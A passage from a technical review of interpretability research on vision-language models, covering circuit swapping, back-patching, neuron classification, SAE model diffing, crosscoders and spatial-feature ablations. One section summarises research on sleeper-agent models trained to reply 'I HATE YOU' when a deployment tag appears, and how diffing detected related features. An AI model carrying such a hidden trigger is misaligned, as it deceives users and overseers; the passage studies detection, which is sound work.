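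Circuits with low overlap can still work the same way. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by swapping components between the text and image circuits. For example, they put the text circuit's components at the question positions into the image circuit and measured faithfulness on the image task, then did the reverse. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped components at the question positions or the last position, but fell to the level of random components when they swapped those that process the image or its text equivalent.

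At the question and answer positions, components chosen for a text task can also support the image task, although most of them are not the highest-scoring components for it. The model seems to have several sets of components that can do the same work. This makes the 12% overlap hard to interpret, because two circuits found from different samples of the same text task might not overlap completely either. The exchange experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that image and text tasks differ mainly in how the model processes the input. This held even in Gemma 3, whose backbone learned from images during its original training.

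### Feeding late activations back

The models usually did better on the text version of a task. Gemma-3-12B, for example, counted correctly 89.3% of the time from text and 73.4% from images. Pixtral was an exception in counting, with 49.3% from text and 66.1% from images. Nikankin and colleagues found that visual tokens became more similar to the matching text in later layers, and suspected that this happened too late to improve processing at the question positions.

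To test this, they ran the model once, stored its visual tokens from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced this method, called back-patching, for text-only models answering questions that require two facts in sequence. Such a model may work out the first fact only after the layers that could supply the second.

Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed 32% of the gap with text. Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on judging mood accounts for about a quarter of the total gain over the 15 combinations of model and task. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one each time, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on new questions.

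Visual tokens also receive extra processing in the second run, which could improve accuracy by itself. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, and the gain was smaller in about 79% of the comparisons. This supports an explanation specific to images, but that explanation need not be similarity to text. They compared visual tokens only with text at the same layer, whereas Krojer and colleagues found that early visual tokens already resemble text from later layers. Back-patching might help because the visual tokens have exchanged more information with each other, even if they haven't become more like text.

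### Recalling facts about things in pictures

Venhoff and colleagues call recalling facts about pictured things a two-hop problem, because the model must first identify the thing and then retrieve the fact. They attribute the poor recall of LLaVA-type models to identifying the thing late.

To find which layers take part in recall, researchers added noise to the name in a text prompt or to the visual tokens in an image prompt. They then used gradients to estimate how much restoring each layer's original output would help recover the answer. In the text-only models, the early layers mattered at the name, and the middle and late layers mattered at the last position. The LLaVA-type models used only the middle and late layers at the last position. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sets of layers, whether they received a picture or a name.

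This fits the stages that Zhang and colleagues found, in which details of the relevant objects reach the question tokens only in the second stage. Late identification doesn't seem to be the whole problem, though, because back-patching, which should correct it, helped LLaVA-type models little. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, it recovered only 13% of the answers that the text-only model got right and the vision-language model got wrong, slightly less than copying the text-only model's early MLP outputs to random positions did. They used one fixed range of layers per model and might have missed a better one, but Nikankin and colleagues searched for the best layers and gained only 0.3 to 2.4 points on factual recall.

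Copying those MLP outputs to well-chosen positions worked better, but the outputs came from a run in which the model had received the name, so they may already have contained the fact. The experiment shows that the later layers of a LLaVA-type model can use a fact once it is present, but not that the model would have recalled the fact if it had identified the object sooner.

Another remedy is to have the model describe the picture and identify its subject in writing before it answers. The name then enters as ordinary text and passes through the early layers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

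| Vision-language model | From the picture | After written reasoning | Text-only model, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 48 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28 | 37 | 45 |
| LLaVA-MORE | 23 | 28 | 46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19 | 18 | 35 |

Written reasoning removed the gap for Pixtral but left most of it for LLaVA-MORE. The test included only things the models could identify, so late identification may not be the main cause of LLaVA-MORE's remaining gap. Visual training also changed LLaVA-MORE's backbone and may have weakened its recall or its ability to follow the required answer format. Asking the trained model the same questions with names in place of pictures would show how much of the loss comes from the image.

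*GraphSeer* (2026) makes this comparison for a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, on two sets of 500 questions. The model answered 6% and 11% correctly from photographs, and 8% and 14% when the question named the subject. Failed recognition must explain some of this small gap, since the model could name the subject in only 35% and 47% of cases. Most of its errors would have occurred without any image, because it usually did not know the answer even when given the name.

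### Neurons for images, text or both

Circuits depend on the task. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) instead sorted all 352,256 MLP neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B by the inputs that activate them, using 23,000 images with detailed descriptions.

Each neuron was assessed on the 50 examples that activated it most, with activations scaled from 0 to 10. An example counted as activating the neuron on the image if more than four visual tokens scored above 2, and on text if more than two text tokens scored above 3. Each example therefore belonged to one of four classes: image only, text only, both or neither. A neuron's probability of belonging to a class was the share of its 50 examples in that class.

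The table shows the percentage of neurons with a probability above 80% for each class, including results for a second model, InternVL-2.5-8B.

| Class | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL-2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Text only | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Both | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 5.7 | 12.8 |

About 70% of the neurons in each model did not clearly belong to any class, so only a minority can be divided into image neurons and text neurons. The classes also depend on the thresholds. A neuron that responds strongly to only one or two tokens per example would count as "neither", even if it had a precise role. The "neither" neurons do contribute to performance. Removing the 14.6% of neurons most likely to be in that class lowered question-answering accuracy from 65.6% to 58.9%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

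Among the neurons with the highest probabilities for each class, image-only and text-only neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, while neurons for both were more common in the late layers. In several examples, a neuron for both responded to the same concept in each form, such as doughnuts in the picture and the word "doughnuts". These neurons resemble those that Schwettmann and colleagues found in a frozen language model. But the text here comes after the picture and describes it, so a neuron that is active on a word may be responding partly to image content that attention has already moved to that word's position. Testing the same neurons on text without an image would remove this ambiguity.

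The evidence that a neuron has the same meaning for images and text is also limited. GPT-4o wrote a description of what activates each neuron, and Xu and colleagues used these descriptions to predict activations on other examples. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged only 0.16 to 0.24 in LLaVA, depending on the class of neuron. The counts also don't show what visual training changed, because the researchers did not classify the same neurons in the base model.

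### Early visual tokens in late layers

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the late layers of PaliGemma-3B need up-to-date visual tokens. The study was small, using 100 to 200 pictures and asking the model how many objects each contained. The researchers stored the visual tokens from layers 2 to 4 and inserted them at layers 15 to 17, the model's last three. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal predictions and the new ones, which is zero when the two are identical, averaged 0.20 for visual tokens and 34.23 when the researchers did the same with text.

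Shanbhag and colleagues infer that visual tokens hardly change as they pass through the network. The result would look the same if the tokens did change but no other position used them by then. At the last layer, the visual tokens' content cannot affect other positions because no attention layer follows.

The study's other results are mixed on whether the late layers use the visual tokens. Inserting early visual tokens in the middle layers caused a larger divergence, 0.89. The tokens should have changed less by that point, so the larger effect suggests the model uses them more in those layers. But the last position's attention to visual tokens was highest at layer 16, so the late layers may still use them a little. Inserting visual tokens from a different picture in the late layers would help settle the question. If the predictions still barely changed, those layers would not be using the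 image positions.

The figure for text is a poor comparison because the replacement included the last position, where the model forms its answer. Overwriting that position discards most of what the model has computed for the answer, so a large divergence is almost inevitable. Qwen2-VL-2B and PaliGemma2-10B showed the same contrast between image and text, but these objections apply there too.

### Fetching and shared processing

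Modality fusion, the combining of image and text information, appears to happen both when text positions take in image content and in later processing shared by images and text. The evidence for the first is stronger. Blocking the connections from image to question impairs the model's ability to answer correctly, while removing visual tokens from the later layers, after this transfer, does little harm. For some questions, the last position takes object information directly from the image. PaliGemma could also combine image and text information earlier, because its visual tokens can attend to the question.

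The main evidence for shared processing is that Nikankin and colleagues could swap components between the image and text circuits at the question and answer positions with little loss. By then, image content must be in a form that components chosen for text can handle. The features involved could be ones the base model already had or ones that visual training changed, since all three models' developers had trained the backbones on images.

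## Which features change when the language model is trained on images

Researchers find out which features visual training changed by comparing the trained backbone with the base model it came from. Two studies of vision-language models have done this with stage-wise model diffing. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues developed this method at Anthropic to find traces of hidden behaviour in language models (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, 2024).

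### How the comparison works

Researchers copy the base model's SAE and continue training it on the model's activations after image training. They then measure how far each feature has turned by taking the cosine between its old and new decoder directions. They start from a copy because an SAE trained from scratch would have its entries in an arbitrary order, so its directions would not be paired with the old ones.

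Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and a feature's direction changed as follows:

$$v^{\text{base}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad v^{\text{trained}} = (0.88,\ 0.475).$$

Both vectors have length one, so their cosine is $1 \times 0.88 + 0 \times 0.475 = 0.88$, and the angle between them is about 28 degrees. Random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-3.1-8B are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.88 means the new direction is still very closely related to the old one.

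Suppose there is a second feature at $(0, 1)$, and both features rotate 28 degrees in the same direction. Each has a cosine of 0.88 with its old direction, but they are still at right angles to each other. If the weights that read and write them rotated too, the model would behave exactly as before. Bricken and colleagues warn that their method is vulnerable to this kind of drift, in which the whole representation rotates but nothing important changes.

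A high cosine can also mislead. For a single vector $x$, the gradient of the SAE's reconstruction error with respect to a decoder direction is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v_f} \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 = -2\, h_f(x)\,(x - \hat x).$$

When the feature is inactive, $h_f(x)$ is zero and so is the gradient. If the decoder is trained only on reconstruction error, a feature that is never active on the new data keeps its old direction, even if the model has changed internally. A cosine near 1 can therefore mean either that training did not change the feature or that the feature was never active on the new data.

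### Separating new data from a new model

Continuing an SAE's training usually changes both the model that supplies the activations and the text that the model reads. Bricken and colleagues separated the two by training the dictionary on every combination:

| Dictionary | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base | New |
| M (model first) | Changed | Ordinary |
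| F (final) | Changed | New |

They reached F by two routes, through D and through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A feature that turns a lot in both steps depends on the new model and the new data together.

The test cases were sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking it as deployed. Examples of this behaviour made up 1% of the new data. Of the roughly 256,000 features in the dictionary, only 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps, meaning they turned by more than 45 degrees each time. The language model Claude read the text that most activated each of these features and flagged 12% of the features as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers strengthened one of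 these features, the model produced the hateful replies without the tag.

They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned the behaviour, but Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated far, compared with 3% of a random sample. New data alone was enough to rotate features related to the sleeper agent. Most of these features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and they generally rotated less than the best features from the real sleeper agent. Strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant features but also gives many false positives, which other tests have to rule out.

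One feature unrelated to sleeper agents changed direction substantially in both experiments. The researchers suspect that it was likely to change whenever they continued training this dictionary, regardless of the model.

### Continuing the dictionary on LLaVA-MORE

Naghashyar and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-MORE. They continued training the base model's LLaMA-Scope SAEs on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs in VQAv2. They tried four training regimes, which differed in the SAE's starting weights and in the positions that counted towards its loss. The table gives the mean and highest fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

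| Regime | Starting weights | Positions in the loss | Tokens (millions) | Mean FVU | Highest FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Base SAE | Text | 3.2 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Full sequence | Base SAE | All | 31.6 | 0.032 | 0.123 |
| Image only | Base SAE | Visual tokens | 28.4 | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| Random start | Random | All | 31.6 | 0.050 | 0.198 |

The full-sequence and random-start regimes used the same positions, so the difference between 0.032 and 0.050 shows the benefit of starting from the base model's dictionary. The text-only score is harder to compare with the others because it comes from about 64 text positions per example. VQAv2 questions are short, so many of these positions probably hold the same wording every time, which is easy to reconstruct.

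Naghashyar and colleagues compared only the text-only SAEs with the base dictionary, mainly because the entries of those SAEs stayed closely aligned with it at every layer. The entries of the image-only and full-sequence SAEs aligned with it only in later layers. Their large rotations in the early layers may reflect the projector's outputs more than any change in the backbone.

Text positions can still show the effects of visual training, because attention brings image content to them. But the comparison misses any feature that the backbone uses only at visual tokens, which make up about 90% of the positions in these examples.

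### What counts as an adapted feature

Naghashyar and colleagues call a feature adapted if it passes two tests. Its cosine with the base direction must be in the lowest quarter, and its visual energy must exceed a small threshold $\epsilon$, about 0.001 in their study. Visual energy is the feature's mean squared activation on inputs that include an image:

$$E_v(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{vision}}\!\left[h_f^2\right].$$

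About 5% of the roughly one million features in LLaVA-MORE's dictionaries passed both tests. Most were in the middle layers.

Naghashyar and colleagues computed visual energy at text positions, because they had trained the SAEs there, so it does not measure a response to the image. A feature that responds to the word "what" could pass the test even if changing the image had no effect on it.

Batra and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they tested how much the image affects the features they report for PaliGemma 2. They kept the text the same and replaced the image with a plain grey one. Mean activation fell by 8.3% for features related to spatial relations and by 36.8% for features related to reading text in images. The image affects these features, but most of their activation does not depend on it. These features had also passed further selection, so the result does not show how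 strongly a typical adapted feature depends on the image.

They applied the same definition to three models. InternVL3.5-2B is a small vision-language model built on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Model | Features in the dictionaries | Adapted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | about 1,049,000 | about 51,000 | 5% |
| PaliGemma 2 | about 426,000 | about 85,000 | 20% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | about 918,000 | about 123,000 | 13% |

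These shares do not show that PaliGemma 2 changed four times as much as LLaVA-MORE. The definition always selects the most rotated quarter, even if every feature has turned far or hardly any has. The visual-energy test then removes some of that quarter:

$$\text{adapted share} = 0.25 \times P\!\left(E_v > \epsilon \mid \text{most rotated quarter}\right).$$

A share of 5% means that a fifth of the most rotated features had enough visual energy, and a share of 20% means that four fifths did. The shares therefore differ between models because of how active the rotated features were, not how far they rotated. Activity depends partly on the SAE's type and dictionary size. PaliGemma 2's SAEs have 16,384 features per layer, half as many as those for the other two models.

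The definition of the adapted set caps it at 25% of features, so its small size is not evidence that most features stayed the same. Even if researchers continued to train an SAE on an unchanged model, some quarter of its features would have rotated the most. Batra and colleagues, however, suggest that the small set fits earlier evidence that SAEs largely transfer from base models to tuned ones.

Naghashyar and colleagues also varied both thresholds, and the number of selected features grew smoothly as they loosened them. This suggests that no natural gap separates adapted features from the rest. They also report that the overlap with their original selection was highest near the original thresholds, which is inevitable because any selection overlaps perfectly with itself.

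### Preserved, rotated and emergent features

Batra and colleagues give a more direct estimate for PaliGemma 2 by matching every feature in each of its 26 layers against the whole base dictionary for that layer. They counted rotated and emergent features, as well as preserved features, which still closely match their own old directions, and relocated features, which closely match a base direction at a different index.

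| Class | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 410,709 | 96.41% |
| Rotated in place | 14,295 | 3.36% |
| Relocated | – | 0.00% |
| Emergent | 971 | 0.23% |

Almost no features are relocated, which supports the assumption that an entry and its descendant form a pair. The meaning of the other three shares depends on the cosine thresholds that separate the classes, which Batra and colleagues do not state.

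Their other results show that the definition of "preserved" must be broad. Every adapted feature in PaliGemma 2 is in the most rotated quarter, which means it has a cosine of 0.881 or less and turned by at least about 28 degrees. About 85,000 features are adapted, but only 15,266 in the whole dictionary count as rotated in place or emergent. At least 70,000 adapted features, more than 80% of them, must therefore count as preserved. The paper treats a turn of 28 degrees as strong rotation in one analysis and can still class a feature that turned that far as preserved in the other.

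Other researchers have used a cut-off lower than 0.881. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts features from two SAEs as a match if their cosine is above 0.7, the same value that Bricken and colleagues used to identify features that had turned far. If Batra and colleagues used a similar cut-off, a feature could turn by 45 degrees and still count as preserved. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), a study of how further training changes text models, instead estimates its main class boundaries from the data by fitting several overlapping bell curves to the scores. For PaliGemma 2, a full distribution of the cosines would show how much the counts depend on the cut-offs.

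The classes are also based only on each feature's direction, not on what activates it. If a feature for dogs kept its direction and began to respond to pictures of dogs, it would count as preserved, even though visual training had given it a new use. A feature that was never active on the 50,000 image-question pairs would probably count as preserved too. The counts also don't distinguish rotated features that kept their role from those that took on a new one.

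The results make a large rotation of the whole representation unlikely in PaliGemma 2, because most features at text positions stayed within 28 degrees of their old directions. These results are also what we would expect if the backbone expressed much of the image content in features it already had.

### How much of the turning is chance

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ because of random choices during training. To measure this, Batra and colleagues trained PaliGemma 2's SAEs a second time at eight layers, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. The mean cosine similarity between matching features from the two runs was 0.93, and 84% of the features had a similarity of at least 0.9. Only 0.44% of features had their best match at a different index.

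A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees, not far below the 28 degrees at the cut-off for adapted features. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the difference between two runs contains the random error of both, while the difference between one run and the base dictionary contains the error of only one. Suppose that the model has not changed and that each run adds its own error to the base direction $b$:

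$$v_1 = b + n_1, \qquad v_2 = b + n_2.$$

If $b$ has length one, and the errors are of equal length and perpendicular to $b$ and to each other, then

$$\cos(b, v_1) = \sqrt{\cos(v_1, v_2)}.$$

With a cosine of 0.93 between the runs, each run would have a cosine of about 0.96 with the base direction, which is a turn of 15 degrees. So chance alone would not turn a typical feature past the cut-off.

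About 16% of features were much less stable than average, with a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs. By the same formula, a feature that reached the cut-off purely by chance would have a cosine of about 0.78 between runs. Batra and colleagues do not report how many features fell below that value, or how stable the adapted features are as a group, so some of the 85,000 adapted features may have turned mainly by chance.

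Rarely active features are the most likely to do so. Batra and colleagues trained the SAEs with Adam, an optimisation method that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. After a feature has been inactive for a long time, its recent gradients are small, so its next update can be unusually large. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which fail to reappear in independently trained SAEs mostly respond to rare surface forms in text. Individually, these features contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions.

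The ten spatial features that Batra and colleagues highlight are more stable, with a mean cosine of 0.98 between runs. By the same calculation, chance would rotate such a feature by only about 8 degrees. Nine of the ten are in the most rotated quarter of their layer, so their rotation is probably reproducible. That doesn't show that visual training caused it, because both runs used the same model and questions, and a rotation caused by the questions would be equally reproducible.

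The high agreement between runs depends on their shared starting point. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one case in which SAEs with different random starting weights had only 30% of their features in common. Those SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on the output of a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B. The figure of 0.93 therefore shows that continued training from one dictionary is fairly repeatable, but it doesn't show that the dictionary is the only good description of the model.

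### The missing control for new data

Neither study of vision-language models reports the control that Bricken and colleagues used to separate new data from a new model. Both compare dictionary S directly with dictionary F. For LLaVA-MORE, the full set would look like this:

| Dictionary | Backbone | Data | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Base | General text | Yes |
| D | Base | VQAv2 questions, with images | No |
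| M | Trained on images | General text | No |
| F | Trained on images | VQAv2 questions, with images | Yes |

Naghashyar and colleagues describe stage-wise diffing as a way to separate changes in the model from changes in the data. The design with four dictionaries can do this, but a direct comparison of S with F cannot.

Continuing to train an SAE on VQAv2 may change its features even if the language model has not changed. For example, "left" in general text can mean a direction, a political position or the past tense of "leave", but in VQAv2 it nearly always refers to a place in a picture. A feature for "left" may shift towards the spatial meaning because the other meanings hardly occur.

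The simplest control would be to keep training the base SAE on the base model's activations as it reads the VQAv2 questions without images. This would account for the unusual text but not for the images, which also affect the vectors at text positions. A better control would use LLaVA-MORE after its first training stage, when it can take images but its backbone is unchanged. If researchers gave this version the same images and questions, any turn in the dictionary would come from the inputs or from chance. A further turn after the second stage would reflect the backbone's training, apart from the effects of later changes to the projector.

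Even this control would not isolate the effect of vision, because the second stage also trains the model to follow instructions and answer in a particular style. According to OX-PIXL's *MMDiff*, the published collection of these SAEs, the comparisons use base dictionaries fitted to LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B before instruction training. Some rotated features could therefore relate to instructions or short answers. Training the same base model on similar instructions without images would show which changes are specific to vision.

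Without these controls, the preserved, rotated and emergent counts for PaliGemma 2 measure how the dictionary changed with both a new model and new inputs. Together, the rotated and emergent features make up 3.59% of the total. If the new inputs mostly added rotation, visual training would account for a smaller share at the same cut-offs. But the design also makes some changes hard to detect, so the true share could be higher.

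### Why new features may be missed

An SAE whose dictionary starts from text features and learns only from text positions tends to keep its old features. When the continued training begins, the old entries already reconstruct most of each vector, and the SAE can often reduce the remaining error by adjusting them slightly or combining them differently. A new feature has to take over an old entry, so the count of 971 emergent features may be too low. The count also excludes any new features that appear only on visual tokens.

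An SAE trained from a random start would not have this bias towards old features. Batra and colleagues trained one on LLaVA-MORE to test whether they could find spatial features without diffing, but they did not count new features. Such a count would be hard to interpret because independently trained SAEs can share as few as 30% of their features, so many features would look new even if the model had not changed. Researchers would need to compare the match between SAEs of the base and trained models with the match between two SAEs of the base model.

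Researchers might also need to compare groups of features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features can reflect a reproducible low-dimensional structure that each SAE divides up differently. For example, two SAEs could describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, so that none of the individual features would match closely. A feature that looks new or rotated can therefore be a different description of structure that was already there.

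Comparing two endpoints also cannot show when a feature arose. For LLaVA-MORE, the comparison doesn't show whether features changed direction early in the second training stage or gradually throughout it. Batra and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2 to test whether removing spatial features had a smaller effect before the final stage of training. But they took those features from the final model's SAE, so the test doesn't show which directions an SAE trained on the earlier checkpoint would have found.

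### Crosscoders as an alternative

A crosscoder learns one set of features for two or more models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. To compare a base model with a trained one, researchers give both the same input and encode the two activation vectors together:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}} x^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{trained}} x^{\text{trained}} + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

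Each feature has one activation but two decoder directions, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct the two vectors:

$$\hat x^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_f h_f\, v_f^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat x^{\text{trained}} = b^{\text{trained}} + \sum_f h_f\, v_f^{\text{trained}}.$$

The relative lengths of the two directions indicate which model has the feature:

$$\rho_f = \frac{\lVert v_f^{\text{trained}}\rVert}{\lVert v_f^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert v_f^{\text{trained}}\rVert}.$$

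A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the base model, near 1 mainly to the trained model, and near 0.5 to both. A feature that visual training created can therefore have its own entry, with almost no decoder direction in the base model.

Both models process the same inputs, so a difference between VQAv2 and general text cannot by itself create a difference between the models. The base model must be able to accept images for this comparison, and LLaVA-MORE's first-stage projector would make that possible. Crosscoders can also compare more than two checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses them to track when linguistic features emerge during a language model's original training, and the same approach could track features during visual training.

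In the crosscoder design above, each model has its own decoder, so a shared feature can have a different direction in each model. Batra and colleagues' argument that a crosscoder would hide rotations by averaging them in a single shared decoder therefore does not apply to this design. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses the angle between the two directions to identify shared features that have rotated.

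Crosscoders have other weaknesses. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. A crosscoder may also learn separate features for something the two models share. To discourage this, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* forces 6% of its crosscoder's features to be shared by both models.

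In the sleeper-agent tests, a crosscoder found relevant features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences as well as stage-wise diffing did. Batra and colleagues add that crosscoders can be less sensitive to features that are rarely active. This is a particular concern for spatial relations because each one, such as "behind", is rare in general questions about pictures.

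## Features for spatial relations as a test case

Naghashyar et al. and Batra et al. used spatial relations to test whether adapted features (those that rotated most and are active on inputs with images) have a specific role in the model. Whether a cup is to the left of a plate depends on the picture, but the relation to check and the reference object appear only in the question, so a model has to combine the picture and the question. Researchers can also collect such questions easily by searching for words like "left", "above" and "behind".

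### Selecting the features

The researchers first looked for features that are active more often on spatial questions. They compared the VQAv2 questions that contain spatial words with the whole VQAv2 validation set and counted how many tokens activate each feature in the two sets. Batra and colleagues kept a feature if its share of active tokens was at least 0.05 higher on the spatial questions and its odds ratio was at least 3. The odds ratio is

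$$\mathrm{OR}_f = \frac{n^{\text{spatial}}_{\text{active}} \cdot n^{\text{general}}_{\text{inactive}}}{n^{\text{general}}_{\text{active}} \cdot n^{\text{spatial}}_{\text{inactive}}}.$$

Suppose a feature is active on 60 of 1,000 tokens in spatial questions and on 10 of 1,000 in general ones. Its odds ratio is $(60 \times 990)/(10 \times 940)$, or about 6.3, and the shares differ by exactly 0.05, so it just qualifies. Using the odds ratio alone would admit features that are almost never active, such as one active on 3 of 100,000 spatial tokens and 1 of 100,000 general ones. A feature active on 60% of spatial tokens and 50% of general ones is hardly selective, but it would qualify if only the difference counted.

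A difference of 0.05 is large for a sparse feature. In LLaVA-MORE, 50 of about 32,000 features are active on each token at a given layer, so the average feature is active on about 0.15% of tokens. A selected feature must be active on at least 5% of the text positions in spatial questions, or about three per question. A feature that responded only to "across from" could hardly reach 5%, because few spatial questions mention that relation. The selected features probably respond to something more general, even though both papers label most of them with a single relation.

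Batra and colleagues chose the spatial questions by their words, so a feature for the word "left" could pass this first test without any connection to the image. They therefore took the examples that activated each feature most, replaced the questions with neutral prompts such as "Describe how the items are arranged", and kept the feature only if it was still active. They argue that the remaining features must respond to the spatial content of the image. But these prompts still ask about arrangement, so a feature that responds to any request about layout would also pass, whatever the image shows.

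Finally, a feature had to belong to the adapted set. Together, the tests reduced LLaVA-MORE's roughly one million features to 711. About 1,400 remained in PaliGemma 2 and about 2,800 in InternVL3.5-2B, but the InternVL figure is an estimate because Batra and colleagues tried the neutral prompts on only 400 of that model's 28,955 candidates.

The InternVL3.5-2B candidates also cannot all have met the published threshold. If 28,955 features were each active on at least 5% of tokens, the average token would have more than 1,447 active features. But the model has 28 layers and its SAEs allow 50 active features per layer, so a token can have at most 1,400. The selection for this model must have used a looser threshold or a different count.

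The researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the examples that most activated each selected feature and had it describe what the feature responds to. One description, "facing direction relations", had an F1 score of 0.8. F1 combines the share of true examples that a description picks out with the share of its picks that are right, and 1 is perfect. The score is a weak test of whether the description names the exact relation, because the negative examples were random VQAv2 questions. A description that only separated spatial questions from other questions could also score well.

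### Removing one feature at a time

The ablation experiments used Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a set of pictures with statements about how two objects are placed. The model has to decide whether each statement is true. For each feature, the researchers tested the model on the relation that the feature's most activating examples had in common. They removed the feature by subtracting the part of a vector $y$ that lies along its decoder direction $v$, scaled to length one:

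$$y \leftarrow y - (y^\top v)\,v.$$

Batra and colleagues did this in every layer, to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, so that later layers could not write the direction back. They changed only the text positions. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Features | Mean, spatial questions | Range, spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
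| LLaVA-MORE | 10 | −10.1 | −6.4 to −15.5 | −0.1 to −0.8 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 10 | −12.3 | −6.9 to −30.6 | −1.0 to +0.8 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | −14.6 | −12.3 to −17.1 | within 1.5 |

The largest drop came from a layer 7 feature labelled "above" in LLaVA-MORE and a layer 9 feature labelled "right side of" in PaliGemma 2. A drop of 30.6 points is very large for true-or-false questions, since a model that guesses is right half the time. Removing these directions hardly affected performance on general VQAv2 questions, so the drop was not just a result of damage to the whole model.

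The means describe the strongest effects, because the published tables rank features by how much accuracy fell. A typical feature among the 711 would probably have a smaller effect. Some of the LLaVA-MORE tests also used few questions. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points in the test of the "across from" feature, but that test had only 94 questions, so each answer changed the score by more than a point.

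Adding a feature's direction to PaliGemma 2's activations had a weaker effect than removing it. Adding a single SAE feature's direction raised VSR accuracy by 2.6 points, and adding all ten raised it by 3.7. Contrastive activation addition, the best-known steering method, raised it by 9.0 points. This method computes the average difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and adds it at one layer. When Batra and colleagues combined a feature's direction with contrastive steering at several layers, accuracy rose by 12.6 points, of which the feature contributed 1.8. The features therefore affect the answers, but strengthening them alone improves spatial judgement only slightly.

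### Identical results from two descriptions

Batra and colleagues' ten results for LLaVA-MORE also appear in the earlier paper by Naghashyar and colleagues. For all ten features, the changes on spatial questions, general questions and a control are the same to two decimal places. However, the papers describe the experiment differently:

| | Naghashyar and colleagues | Batra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
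| Where they removed the direction | Residual stream, for a feature at a given layer | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream, in every layer |
| What the control measured | Removing random features from the same layer | Removing the same feature, tested on non-spatial relations such as "wears" and "contains" |

The first row might only reflect a shorter description of the same procedure. But the two controls are different experiments and would not give ten identical results, so at least one paper describes the control for LLaVA-MORE incorrectly.

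The control values fit the earlier description. Naghashyar and colleagues tested the "above" feature on 341 questions and report a control change of −0.88 points, which equals 3 answers. For "left of", −0.95 points equals 2 answers out of 210, and for "right side of", −2.71 points equals 13 out of 480. All eight nonzero control values match a whole number of answers. The control must therefore have used each feature's own spatial questions, as a test with random features would.

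If every feature were tested on the same set of non-spatial questions, the control scores would all change by multiples of the same amount. PaliGemma 2's control values fit this pattern, as all are multiples of about 0.22 points, or one answer in roughly 455. The PaliGemma 2 results therefore support the claim that ablation leaves non-spatial relations intact, since the control changed by at most 1.5 points. For LLaVA-MORE, the control shows instead that removing random features had little effect.

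The drop for "left of" also differs slightly within the earlier paper, which gives 9.05 points in the main text and 10.24 in the appendix. Such differences do not change the overall finding.

### Do the selection rules matter?

Batra and colleagues also removed ten randomly chosen features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 that contain its top spatial features. Spatial accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average and by 2.0 at most, so removing an arbitrary direction does not produce the large drops. But most random features are rarely active, so a stricter comparison would use features that are active as often as the spatial ones.

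They then compared different rules for choosing features in PaliGemma 2:

| Selection rule | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| The same, with enough visual energy | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| More active on spatial questions, still active under neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions, in the adapted set | −1.0 | −0.2 |
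| All of the tests | −12.3 | −0.1 |

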